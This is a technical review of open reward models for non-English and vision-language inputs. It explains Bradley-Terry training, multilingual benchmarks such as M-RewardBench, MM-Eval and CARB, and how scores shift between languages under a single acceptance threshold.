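# Open reward models for non-English and vision-language inputs

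## What a reward model does, and what another language or an image changes

A reward model scores or ranks another AI system's answers to a prompt, as a stand-in for human preference. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which they adjust a language model towards answers that people like better. Some answers can be checked by a rule instead, such as a mathematical result against the known solution or a program against its tests. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) therefore list rule-based rewards beside learned ones in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. But no simple rule can check whether a reply in Turkish is tactful or whether a description of a photograph is good, so training relies on the learned score in those cases. Developers have mostly built and tested reward models on English text, as Gureja, Miranda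 and colleagues (2024) point out in *M-REWARDBENCH*.

### From a preference pair to a score

The basic data for a reward model is the preference pair, which is a prompt with two answers, one labelled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test set for reward models, includes a simple example. The prompt is a question about what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The chosen answer reaches "acute scalene". One rejected answer claims that 80° is greater than 90° and concludes that the triangle is obtuse.

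A reward model is usually built from an ordinary language model, which takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token, the language model computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and its last layer turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Developers replace that layer with a scoring head, a linear layer that turns the hidden state at the final token of the answer into a single number. This number is the score $r(x, y)$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$.

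At first the score means nothing. Training ties it to the labels through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, in which the probability that people prefer one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the labelled preference:

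$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Suppose the model scores the acute answer 3 and the obtuse answer 1. The margin is 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If the scores are reversed, the margin is minus 2, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is about 2.13. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. The slope of the loss is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second, so training pushes the scores about seven times as hard for a pair in the wrong order as for a pair in the right order by the same margin.

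A reward model's predicted preference between two answers to the same prompt depends only on the difference between their scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state as a lemma that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Scores of 103 and 101 therefore express the same preference as 3 and 1. A score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another doesn't necessarily mean that the first answer is better. This is true even if the prompts are the same question in English and Thai, because the loss by itself doesn't set a common zero for their scores.

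### What people do with the score

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training text. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected score.

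*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not use that second network. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, scores them all, subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. With scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3, so training makes the last answer more likely and the first two less likely. The same bonus added to every answer's score cancels out, but a bonus for answers in one language does not cancel if the group mixes languages.

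Best-of-N samples N answers, scores them and shows the user the top one, without changing any weights. Malik and colleagues used 16 answers per prompt in their experiments. A developer can also sample many answers and use those with the best scores as training text. Reward models can filter preference data as well. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a reward model over tens of millions of public preference pairs. They accepted pairs directly if the model's confidence in the existing label was high enough, and used language models to check others. Of 40 million pairs, 26 million ended up in the training set. A reward model that is weak in some language would let the wrong pairs into that set.

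### Scalar models, implicit models and judges

The reward models described so far, which give each answer one number, are called scalar reward models (some papers write "classifier"). Skywork-Reward-V2 is an open series of eight such models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which Liu and colleagues trained using only the Bradley-Terry loss.

An implicit reward model comes out of direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues. DPO skips the separate reward model and trains the language model itself on preference pairs, raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. The loss is again Bradley-Terry, with this quantity as the score:

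$$\hat{r}(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction compares the answer's probability under the trained model $\pi$ with its probability under the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the copy from which training started. The constant $\beta$ sets how far the two models may drift apart. After training, anyone with both models can compute the ratio for any answer and use it as a score. Researchers have tested the open model Tülu 2 DPO in this way.

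A judge, or generative reward model, writes its verdict as text. Aya Expanse, an openly released multilingual language model, can act as a judge with a suitable prompt and no change to its architecture. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints a well-known judge prompt. It contains the user's question, both answers, and instructions to write a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or tie. It also contains an instruction to disregard the order and length of the answers, which suggests that both can bias a judge. Position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of its place in the prompt, can arise only when both answers share a prompt, so it doesn't affect a scalar model, which scores each answer in a separate pass. A critic is a judge trained specifically to evaluate answers and explain its evaluations. LLaVA-Critic is a critic for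 answers about images.

A judge that can explain its verdicts is not necessarily more accurate than a reward model that can't. In the 2025 ranking by Malik and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model came first with 84.1, ahead of the proprietary Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge with 79.5. Stronger judges have appeared since, so the order may well have changed. The ranking also used general text prompts, so it is weak evidence of how accurate these models are on Hindi or photographs.

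### Pairwise accuracy, and the English starting point

The standard measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. Random guessing gives 50%. The measure discards the margin, so a pair the model gets right by 0.01 counts as much as one it gets right by 5.

RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) presented in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, made this the common measure for English. It has 2,985 pairs: 358 of ordinary chat, 456 of harder chat with trick questions, 740 on safety and 1,431 on reasoning. Lambert and colleagues looked for pairs with a definite reason for the label. For instance, a coding pair contrasts a correct function with a buggy version, and some safety pairs contrast a refusal with a harmful reply. The best open model in their first results scored 89.0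 overall but 76.8 on the harder chat. Much of the multilingual evidence derives from RewardBench because Gureja and colleagues later machine-translated it into 23 other languages.

High scores on RewardBench turned out to be weaker evidence of a good reward model than they seemed. Liu and colleagues re-tested an open 27-billion-parameter model that scores 95.0 on RewardBench, and it scored 72.5 on RewardBench 2. Part of the drop comes from the test format, since RewardBench 2 mostly asks the model to pick one correct answer out of four, and guessing gives only 25%. The prompts are also harder and mostly new.

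A reward model's accuracy may also not predict how well the systems it helps to train will perform. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) reported in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that, among the top models of the time, a higher RewardBench score was associated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues found that, across 113 reward models, the RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of best-of-N answers. In 17 training runs with PPO, the score predicted much less: reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about equally good policies, and results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy descended from different base models. Low accuracy is therefore a bad sign for both uses, while high accuracy is good evidence for best-of-N but rather weak evidence for reinforcement learning. The same caution applies to accuracy measured in Arabic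 or on questions about charts.

### Putting an image in front of the scorer

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. In the common design, an image encoder, which is a separate neural network, divides the image into small patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A small connecting network converts these lists into image tokens, which have the same format that the language model uses for words. The language model processes the image and text tokens together in one sequence, so the hidden state at the end of the answer can contain information from both the image and the text.

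From there, building a reward model takes the same operation as before. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, start from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, remove the layer that predicts the next token and attach a linear scoring head. The score becomes $r(v, q, a)$, for image $v$, question $q$ and answer $a$, and the loss keeps its form:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(v, q, a_{\text{chosen}}) - r(v, q, a_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

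The image $v$ is the same in both terms, and the formula does not require the score to depend on it. If wording alone distinguishes chosen from rejected answers in the training data, the loss can fall close to zero without the model using the image tokens.

The triangle example shows how easily this could happen. If the angles appear only in a drawing and the text contains only the question, someone who has never seen the drawing can still tell that the earlier rejected answer is wrong, because it claims that 80° is greater than 90°. But if the rejected answer instead reports angles of 27°, 53° and 100° and concludes that the triangle is obtuse, the angles add up to 180° and the reasoning is sound, so the error can be found only by checking the drawing. A reward model might get the first pair right and the second wrong, and a test set full of pairs like the first would not reveal the problem.

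### Two questions, and what it takes to check them

When the triangle prompt and both answers are translated into Indonesian, 80° is still less than 90°, so the chosen answer should still score higher. A reward model can fail by reversing the order, which lowers pairwise accuracy. It can also keep the order within each language but score the English version of an answer above the Indonesian one. Pairwise accuracy doesn't detect this second failure when every pair is in a single language.

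Scoring the pairs again without the image directly tests whether the score depends on it. Li and colleagues do this in two ways, by withholding images from a trained reward model and by training a second one without any images. If accuracy barely changes, the pairs did not require the image.

Which of these checks outsiders can run depends on what has been released. With open weights, anyone can score new pairs in any language, with or without the image. An implicit reward model, such as one trained with DPO, needs two sets of weights, its own and those of its reference model, so RewardBench could include DPO models only where the reference model was available. Outsiders can't tell from the weights alone which languages the preference data contained or whether it included test questions. Without the data, they also can't train the same model without images for comparison. Code provides smaller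 details that still affect scores, such as the exact prompt for a judge. RewardBench's data and code are open, under licences that permit reuse.

Open data lets researchers trace a reward model's strengths to their source. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models from several base models on two public preference collections, separately and combined. One collection helped with safety and the other with factual accuracy, while skill in mathematics came mostly from the base model. Finding out why a reward model is poor at Hindi requires the same kind of experiment. Comparing finished models on a leaderboard is a weak substitute because they are often closely related. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench in 2025 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had learned from very similar data.

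## How far accuracy falls outside English

The most direct way to compare a reward model's judgement in English and in Hindi is to translate English preference pairs into Hindi and score them again. Gureja and colleagues built M-RewardBench this way, using Google Translate to put the RewardBench pairs into 23 languages (apparently counting Chinese once for each of its two scripts). They had people evaluate the translations, then removed pairs whose prompts contained several translation errors or made sense only in English, such as a request for two rhymes for "moon" or for corrections to the grammar of an English sentence. They also dropped coding requests that machine translation handled badly, such as questions about Excel functions.

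The translated test keeps 2,869 of the 2,985 English pairs in each language. Of the 116 missing pairs, 111 came from ordinary or harder chat, so the test leaves out some of the prompts that depend most on knowing a particular language.

RewardBench has no translation tasks, so Gureja and colleagues added 800 pairs of translations from MAPLE, a dataset in which human translators rated five translations of each source text. Each easy pair contains the best-rated and worst-rated translations of a text, and each hard pair contains two of the other three with similar ratings. All the translations are between English and either German or Chinese. GPT-4o picked the better translation in 98% of the easy pairs from English into Chinese, but in only 61% of the hard pairs from English into German.

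### The 2024 results and what the averages hide

Gureja and colleagues tested about two dozen models, and all of them scored lower on the translated pairs than in English. Judges lost 3% on average and 6% at worst. Scalar and implicit reward models lost more than 8% on average and more than 13% at worst. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average across the languages, at 83.5. Models with higher English scores also tended to have higher multilingual averages, with a correlation of 0.92.

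A model's multilingual average is a poor guide to its accuracy in any single language. URM Llama 3.1 8B, a scalar model, and Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google that served as a judge, have similar averages of 76.2 and 76.6. But URM is the better choice in Spanish, where it scores 79.8 to Gemma's 77.6, and Gemma is clearly the better choice in Hebrew, where it scores 75.0 to URM's 64.0. The most uneven model was Tülu 2.5 13B, another scalar model, which scored 75.2 in Portuguese and 56.3 in Hindi, not far above guessing.

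Gureja and colleagues found that accuracy tends to be higher in languages with more available training data, but this explains only part of the pattern. Their published scores, averaged over all 23 models in the full results, are highest for Portuguese (about 70) and lowest for Persian (about 64), yet the classification they used puts both languages in the same resource class. Hebrew, Hindi and Greek score just above Persian. All four languages use different non-Latin scripts, so how a model splits a script into tokens may matter too, although the experiments didn't test this.

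The drops also differ by category. Compared with English, URM's accuracy fell by 20.8 points on chat, 6.6 on reasoning and 3.4 on safety. Across the ten best models, the average drops were 6.2 points for chat, 5.6 for harder chat, 6.0 for safety and 2.3 for reasoning. (These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives 5.96 for harder chat, which is the table's figure for safety.) Three models account for most of the average chat drop, with losses of 10.3, 20.4 and 20.8 points. The other seven, all judges, each lost less than 3. Reasoning probably dropped less partly because many of its pairs contrast correct and faulty program code, most of which should read the same in any language.

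### Agreement with the English verdicts

A drop in accuracy is a net figure, so it can be small even when many verdicts change. If a reward model gets 80 of 100 pairs right in English and 77 right in Hindi, it may have changed its verdict on just 3 pairs. But if its 20 English mistakes and 23 Hindi mistakes are on entirely different pairs, it changed its verdict on 43.

Gureja and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for the agreement between two sets of labels. Here the two sets are a model's verdicts in English and its verdicts on the same pairs in another language:

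$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement $p_o$ is the share of pairs with the same verdict in both languages, and $p_e$ is the share that would match by chance. If each of the two answers wins about half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, 3 changed verdicts give a kappa of 0.94, while 43 give 0.14.

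Kappa compares a model's verdicts in another language with its own English verdicts, not with correct labels, so a less accurate model can be more consistent. For example, a model that gets 72 of 100 pairs right in English and 70 in Hindi, with only 2 changed verdicts, would have a kappa of 0.96 because it repeats its mistakes. Gureja and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B was more accurate on average than Meta's open model Llama 3 70B (76.6 against 71.8), but Llama agreed more with its own English verdicts.

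Every model ranked some response pairs differently in the other languages than in English. Most of these disagreements were in chat, with fewer in reasoning and safety, where the labels are more objective. One possible explanation is that many chat pairs are so close in quality that a small change in wording can reverse the ranking. Low agreement between languages matters to developers even when accuracy does not fall, because training may lead a system to answer the same question differently in different languages.

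### Newer models on the same test

Researchers still use M-RewardBench, and newer open models score well above the leaders of 2024. *MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) compares its own multilingual judges with others. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats part of that comparison and adds DIBJudge, a judge trained to ignore signs of machine translation. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) reports scores for a scalar model and two judges needed for its training experiments. The table also includes MM-Eval, a multilingual benchmark not made up of translated RewardBench pairs. Figures are percentages, and a dash means the paper's results table has no such score.

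| Model | Type | M-RewardBench | English RewardBench | MM-Eval | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | judge | 83.5 | – | – | Gureja and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | judge | 81.1 | – | – | Gureja and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | judge | 85.8 | 86.0 | 71.9 | Zhang, Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | judge | 86.6 | 88.8 | 82.0 | Anugraha and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | scalar | 88.2 | – | – | Zhang, Basirat and Elliott |
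| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | judge | 89.0 | 89.6 | 76.3 | Anugraha and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-120B | judge | 89.1 | 90.3 | 85.0 | Anugraha and colleagues |
| mR3-Qwen3-14B | judge | 89.2 | 90.8 | 86.1 | Anugraha and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | judge | 90.8 | – | – | Zhang, Basirat and Elliott |
| DIBJudge-Qwen3-8B | judge | 91.4 | 91.0 | 87.5 | Zhang, Chen and colleagues |

The newer judges score at most about 2 points lower on the translated pairs than on the English ones, and DIBJudge scores slightly higher on the translated pairs. Part of the progress comes from better base models. Qwen3-8B, a general open model with no special training as a judge, beats GPT-4 Turbo's 2024 score.

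Small differences between rows from different papers mean little, since even the two results for GPT-4o are almost 5 points apart. In the 2024 tests it lost between 2.8 and 6.0 points outside English in every category, while in the later comparison it lost almost nothing overall. The model version, judge prompt and averaging method could each have contributed. Gureja and colleagues told the judge which languages to expect. Anugraha and colleagues gave their instructions in English, had the judges reason in English and averaged five runs. They found that judges did best with English instructions and reasoning, and worst when both were in the language of the pair. A score of 89 therefore describes a judge set up in English, which may not be how a developer in Jakarta would use it.

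It's less clear how much scalar models have improved. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was built on a multilingual base model but trained only on English preference data, and its score of 88.2 is higher than any from 2024. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott list no English score beside it, so the size of its drop is unknown. Its scores in six European languages average 90.7, which means it averages about 87.3 in the remaining languages. By the same calculation, the judge Qwen3.6-35B-A3B averages 91.3 in the six European languages and 90.6 in the rest. The scalar model is thus still more uneven than the judge, though much less so than URM was.

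Some recent models still judge poorly, which can change the conclusion of an experiment. Magistral-Small-2509, an open model from 2025, averages 78.9 on M-RewardBench. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott used both it and Qwen3.6 to check whether their training method had brought a 3-billion-parameter model closer to a larger rival. The gap narrowed in all seven languages when Qwen3.6 was the judge, but the method seemed to work only in English when Magistral was. The researchers suspect that Magistral judges other languages poorly, and its M-RewardBench score supports this. If they had used only Magistral, they might have concluded that their method doesn't transfer to other languages.

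*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 computational linguistics papers that used language models as judges across several languages or in languages with little training data. Most of these papers used a single judge model, and they often did not check it adequately against human judgement.

### Whether the better answer stays better in translation

A lower score on translated Hindi pairs means that a reward model judges answers less well for Hindi speakers only if the chosen answer is still the better one after translation, the translated prompts resemble what Hindi speakers ask, and Hindi speakers share the preferences behind the English labels.

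Gureja and colleagues checked the labels by showing native speakers a sample of translated pairs and asking which answer they preferred. The native speakers' agreement with the original labels rose after filtering and corrections, from 84.1% to 94.2% for Hindi, from 86.7% to 95.3% for Indonesian and from 80.0% to 98.0% for Spanish.

Better translations account for only part of that improvement. Most of the disagreements were over safety pairs, in which the annotators preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. Gureja and colleagues treated these choices as errors, discussed them with the annotators and updated labels to match what the subset was supposed to test. This is defensible for a safety test, but it makes the later agreement weaker evidence that native speakers would choose the same answers on their own.

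Even in the later figures, native speakers disputed the label on 2 to 6% of pairs. A reward model that matched those native speakers perfectly would score between 94 and 98%, and the judges' average drop in 2024 was only 3%. Some of these disputes would also occur in English, so translation isn't responsible for all of them. Still, a drop of 2 or 3 points is too small to attribute to the reward model with any confidence.

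A comparison of translators supports the same conclusion. Gureja and colleagues made a second version of the benchmark with NLLB 3.3B, an open model that translates less well than Google Translate. Scores were 1 to 3 points higher on the Google version. GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, scored 83.5 on the Google version and 81.2 on the NLLB version. The reward models were the same, so the difference came from the translated text.

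If professional human translation raised accuracy by as much again, the average drop for judges would nearly disappear, while scalar and implicit models would still be well below their English scores. Gureja and colleagues didn't test human translations, so we can't tell from these results whether it would. The assumption that labels remain correct after translation seems good enough for measuring the large drops of 2024, such as URM's in Hebrew, but not for ranking current judges that are a point apart.

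### Whether translated prompts resemble real ones

A translated benchmark contains questions that English speakers asked or that researchers wrote in English. Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *MM-Eval*, argue against translating whole preference datasets, because translation introduces errors and misses problems that arise only in multilingual use. Their benchmark has 4,981 pairs in 18 languages, divided into five parts:

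- **Chat** has 444 pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked.
- **Linguistics** has 450 pairs on rhymes, alphabetical order and words that sound alike, based on word lists that human annotators compiled.
- **Language hallucination** has 1,203 pairs, in which the rejected answer contains stray words from other languages.
- **Reasoning** has 1,970 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, which a language model wrote in the language of the question.
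- **Safety** has 914 pairs, each with a refusal and a harmful answer.

A separate part, in 122 languages, compares the size of the scores across languages.

Only part of MM-Eval is native-language material. The mathematics questions come from a translated dataset, and GPT-4o translated the language-hallucination prompts before native speakers revised them. Google Translate produced the safety prompts and harmful answers, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the refusals. The chat and linguistics parts are closest to what people write in their own languages, but together they contain fewer than 900 pairs.

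The 12 models that Son and colleagues tested averaged 68.9%. The best was a scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, at 76.2%, ahead of GPT-4 at 74.6%. Its lead is due entirely to the safety part, where Skywork chose the refusal in 81.7% of pairs and GPT-4 in 42.6%. Without that part, GPT-4 averages 82.6% and Skywork 74.8%. On the human-ranked chat pairs, GPT-4 scores 72.4% and Skywork 63.5%. The results on native conversations therefore give no reason to doubt that judges had the advantage in 2024, as they did on M-RewardBench.

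The safety results are hard to interpret because the harmful answers are machine translations and the refusals are not. Son and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because the refusals are safer and more fluent and so should be preferred either way. But Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) later showed judges human-written texts next to versions that had been machine-translated into another language and back, and GPT-4o tended to favour the machine versions, particularly in languages with little training data. A judge with this bias could choose a harmful answer partly because it's a translation. M-RewardBench doesn't detect the bias, because both answers in each pair are machine translations, so a preference for translated text has little effect on which one wins.

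Results for newer models suggest that accuracy depends heavily on the test material. Nemotron-Multilingual-49B is 2.4 points ahead of Qwen3-8B on M-RewardBench but 5.7 points behind it on MM-Eval. Anugraha and colleagues also tested their models on IndoPref, an Indonesian preference benchmark. None of the models in their comparison reached 75 on it, though several scored about 89 on M-RewardBench. An average of 89 over translated pairs therefore doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on other Indonesian material. The gap of 14 points or more doesn't measure how much translated pairs overstate accuracy, because IndoPref may just have harder pairs or noisier labels.

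The drop in accuracy also depends on which languages are tested. All the languages in M-RewardBench are high-resource or mid-resource under the classification Gureja and colleagues used. MM-Eval includes Swahili, Basque and Galician, and Son and colleagues report significantly lower accuracy in low-resource languages on its linguistics and safety parts. The small gaps in the table above therefore apply to languages such as Polish and Vietnamese and can't be assumed for Swahili.

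### Whether the same preferences hold elsewhere

Some preferences should hold everywhere, such as preferring a correct proof to an incorrect one, but others may not. Among cases of disagreement with a native speaker, Gureja and colleagues list a pair of Indonesian answers to a prompt about the effects of deliberately taking many sleeping pills. One answer declines to discuss it, and the other warns of serious complications and death. The disagreement need not be cultural, since two English speakers could easily disagree about these answers too. A few examples like this can't establish how often preferences differ between countries.

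*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly. Its benchmark, CARB, has 8,576 prompts on everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and language, covering ten cultures that each have their own language. The reward model has to pick the one appropriate answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Strong language models wrote the appropriate answers using reference material about the right culture, while models given material that didn't match wrote the others. Three annotators checked 200 prompts per culture and agreed more than 80% of the time.

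The best model was Qwen3-235B, an open language model used as a judge, with an average of 76.5. Seven of the top ten models were judges, and the best scalar model came fifth with 73.0. Safety was easy for all the models. Values were the hardest domain and the one where results varied most between cultures.

On CARB, accuracy doesn't always fall outside English. Qwen3-235B scored 83.4 on the German set, 71.5 on the English set and 69.9 on the Arabic set. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a scalar model, scored highest in English (77.5) and lowest in Vietnamese (64.3). Each culture has its own questions, so a low score may mean the questions were hard. Comparing models within one culture is therefore safer than comparing one model's scores across cultures. For example, INF-ORM beats Qwen3-235B by 6 points on the English set but trails it by 14 on the Vietnamese set.

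CARB also has difficulties with translation and labels. Its questions about values come from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and GPT-4o translated them from English. A single correct answer suits these questions less well than it suits questions about idioms, because people in the same country disagree about values.

The strongest evidence that translated English preferences leave something out comes from two experiments by Zhang and colleagues. In the first, 20 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers to questions from three multilingual benchmarks of cultural and regional knowledge. M-RewardBench scores were only weakly related to the results. In the second, 17 reward models each guided a training run with GRPO. M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained models' performance, a relationship that wasn't statistically significant,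 while CARB scores explained more than 60%.

The comparison somewhat favours CARB, because both CARB and the outcome benchmarks concern culture. GPT-4o also helped write CARB's prompts and rated the answers on two of the three outcome benchmarks. M-RewardBench may still predict whether a system will be good at mathematics or at following instructions in Korean. On less specialised material, however, Son and colleagues found that MM-Eval scores were significantly related to the quality of best-of-N answers, while scores on English and machine-translated benchmarks were not. A developer choosing a reward model for Korean users would therefore do better to test it on Korean material than to rely on its score on translated RewardBench pairs.

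## When the same answer scores higher in another language

A reward model can rank answers correctly within each language and still score answers in one language higher than the same answers in another. Pairwise accuracy doesn't detect this gap. Suppose the model gives a good English answer 3 and a bad one 1, and gives their Hindi translations 8 and 6. Its accuracy is 100% in both languages, yet the bad Hindi answer outscores the good English one. A developer who accepts every answer above 5 will accept both Hindi answers and neither English answer.

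### Why training leaves the level open

Because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between two scores, any number $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the answer cancels out:

$$\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x, y_{\text{rejected}}) + c(x)\big) = r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})$$

A Hindi translation of an English question is a different prompt, so $c$, the constant added to the score of every answer to a prompt, can be 0 for the English version and 5 for the Hindi one without changing the loss. This remains true after adding Hindi preference pairs, as long as each pair compares two answers to the same prompt.

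Training a reward model on pairs of answers gives no information about a score bonus that depends on the answer's language unless some pairs contain answers in different languages.

This follows from the formula, not from an experiment. It shows that a shift between languages can survive training, but not whether one will arise or which language it would favour. It applies only to models trained with this loss. A general language model that acts as a judge and gives marks from 1 to 5 has a fixed scale, but it may still use that scale differently in different languages.

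Some training recipes add a term that does influence the overall level of the scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an option in TRL, a software library for this kind of training, that penalises average rewards that differ from zero. If the training data is all English, the penalty acts directly only on English scores. Even with multilingual data, an average of zero in each language makes scores comparable across languages only if the answers are about equally good in each.

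### The same answers in 23 languages

To test whether scores shift with language, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, scored the same answers in English and in 22 other languages from M-RewardBench. They tested four scalar reward models and four judges. The judges received instructions in the language of the answer and marked each answer from 1 to 5. They used 100 prompts per language in each of four categories, and analyzed only the rejected answer to each prompt because scores for chosen answers bunch near the top of the scale.

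The judges' average marks ranged from 3.20 for Italian to 3.71 for Hindi, with English at 3.25. Zhou and colleagues put the typical shift at about 0.4 to 0.5 points. The scalar models' raw scores have different scales, so they rescaled each model's scores. English then scored lowest of all 23 languages and Greek highest. The differences between languages were statistically significant for all eight evaluators.

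Scalar models tended to give higher scores in languages with less text on the web. Zhou and colleagues compared each language's average score with its share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. The Spearman correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that the two rankings are exact opposites. The association was weaker for the judges. Indonesian was an exception among the scalar models. It has fewer resources than most of the other languages, but only English scored lower.

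The evaluators roughly agree on which languages score highest and lowest, but much less on the size of each shift. Two scalar models built on the same Llama base had a correlation of 0.59 between their average scores per language, and for some other pairs the correlation was close to zero. M-Prometheus, the only one of the eight trained specifically for multilingual evaluation, doesn't fit the pattern well. Averaged over the four categories, it scored Arabic (2.57) and Hebrew (2.71) lower than English (2.92).

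Zhou and colleagues also tested two newer judges, which they describe as frontier models. GPT-4.1-mini's average marks differed by up to 0.63 points between languages, and Qwen3-32B's by up to 1.28. Both tended to give higher marks in languages with less web text. But both models date from 2025 and neither was its developer's largest at the time, so this is limited evidence about the strongest judges of late 2026.

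### One threshold for every language

A shift of half a point matters most when a developer uses one cut-off for all languages. Zhou and colleagues set the cut-off for each scalar model and category at the median score, so that about half of the answers passed overall. They compared the pass rates across languages, then repeated the comparison after subtracting each language's average shift from its scores. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest pass rates, in percentage points.

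| Category | One cut-off for all languages | After subtracting each language's shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 33.8 | 13.5 |
| Harder chat | 43.0 | 13.0 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 |
| Average | 33.4 | 11.6 |

These figures seem to be averages over the four scalar models, because one model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, has a larger gap on safety than the table shows. With a single cut-off for both languages, 67% of the rejected answers to safety prompts pass in Ukrainian, compared with 23% in English. The model had the best average in the 2024 MM-Eval results, and its pairwise accuracy on the safety prompts is 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would probably consider it usable in both.

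One prompt is the loaded question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" The chosen answer challenges the premise and the rejected answer accepts it. Skywork ranks them correctly in both languages, but it scores the rejected answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. Any cut-off between those two scores would block the rejected answer in English and accept it in Ukrainian.

The example shows that two languages with similar accuracy can have very different acceptance rates, but the 23% and 67% don't measure how much harmful text a real filter would miss. A median cut-off lets half of the rejected answers through by design, and a developer would normally choose a stricter one. Some of the safety prompts only sound dangerous, and the rejected answers to those may be unnecessary refusals. Zhou and colleagues also didn't report how many good answers the same cut-off would block in each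 language.

Skywork is also an extreme case, because on harder chat the language of the answer accounts for 16.5% of the variation in its scores, compared with at most 4% in the other three scalar models. The scalar models' average accuracy on the chat and safety pairs ranges from 83% to 91%, but one of them, URM, is right on only 56% of the Hebrew chat pairs, so in Hebrew it has a problem with ranking answers as well as with the level of its scores.

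Subtracting the average shift removes about 60% of the gap. Part of the gap remains because scores vary most in English and least in Persian, so the same cut-off excludes different shares of answers even when the averages match. Translation also changes some answers' scores more than others, which a single correction per language can't fix. With only 100 answers per language, chance would leave some gap too.

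### How much uncertainty explains

Models can give higher scores in languages with less training data, such as Hindi, even though they generally perform worse in them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model's uncertainty about what makes a good Hindi answer leads it to score more leniently.

They measured this uncertainty with the language model underlying each scalar model. The measure is the negative log-likelihood of an answer, the total "surprise" over its tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_T$ given the prompt $x$:

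$$\text{NLL} = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} \log P(t_j \mid t_{<j}, x)$$

Languages with a higher total also had higher average scores. The Spearman correlation was 0.81 with all scalar models combined and between 0.35 and 0.67 for individual models. The lowest, for URM, wasn't statistically significant.

The total is hard to interpret because it grows with the number of tokens. With URM's base model, the average total is 9,441 in Hebrew and 3,603 in English, but the average per token is almost the same (33.97 and 33.52). Hebrew's higher total therefore comes almost entirely from the tokenizer splitting Hebrew text into more tokens. Zhou and colleagues argue that the total is still the right measure, since all languages express the same content. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that reward models tend to favour longer answers regardless of quality. A preference for answers with more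 tokens could produce much the same correlation even if uncertainty played no role.

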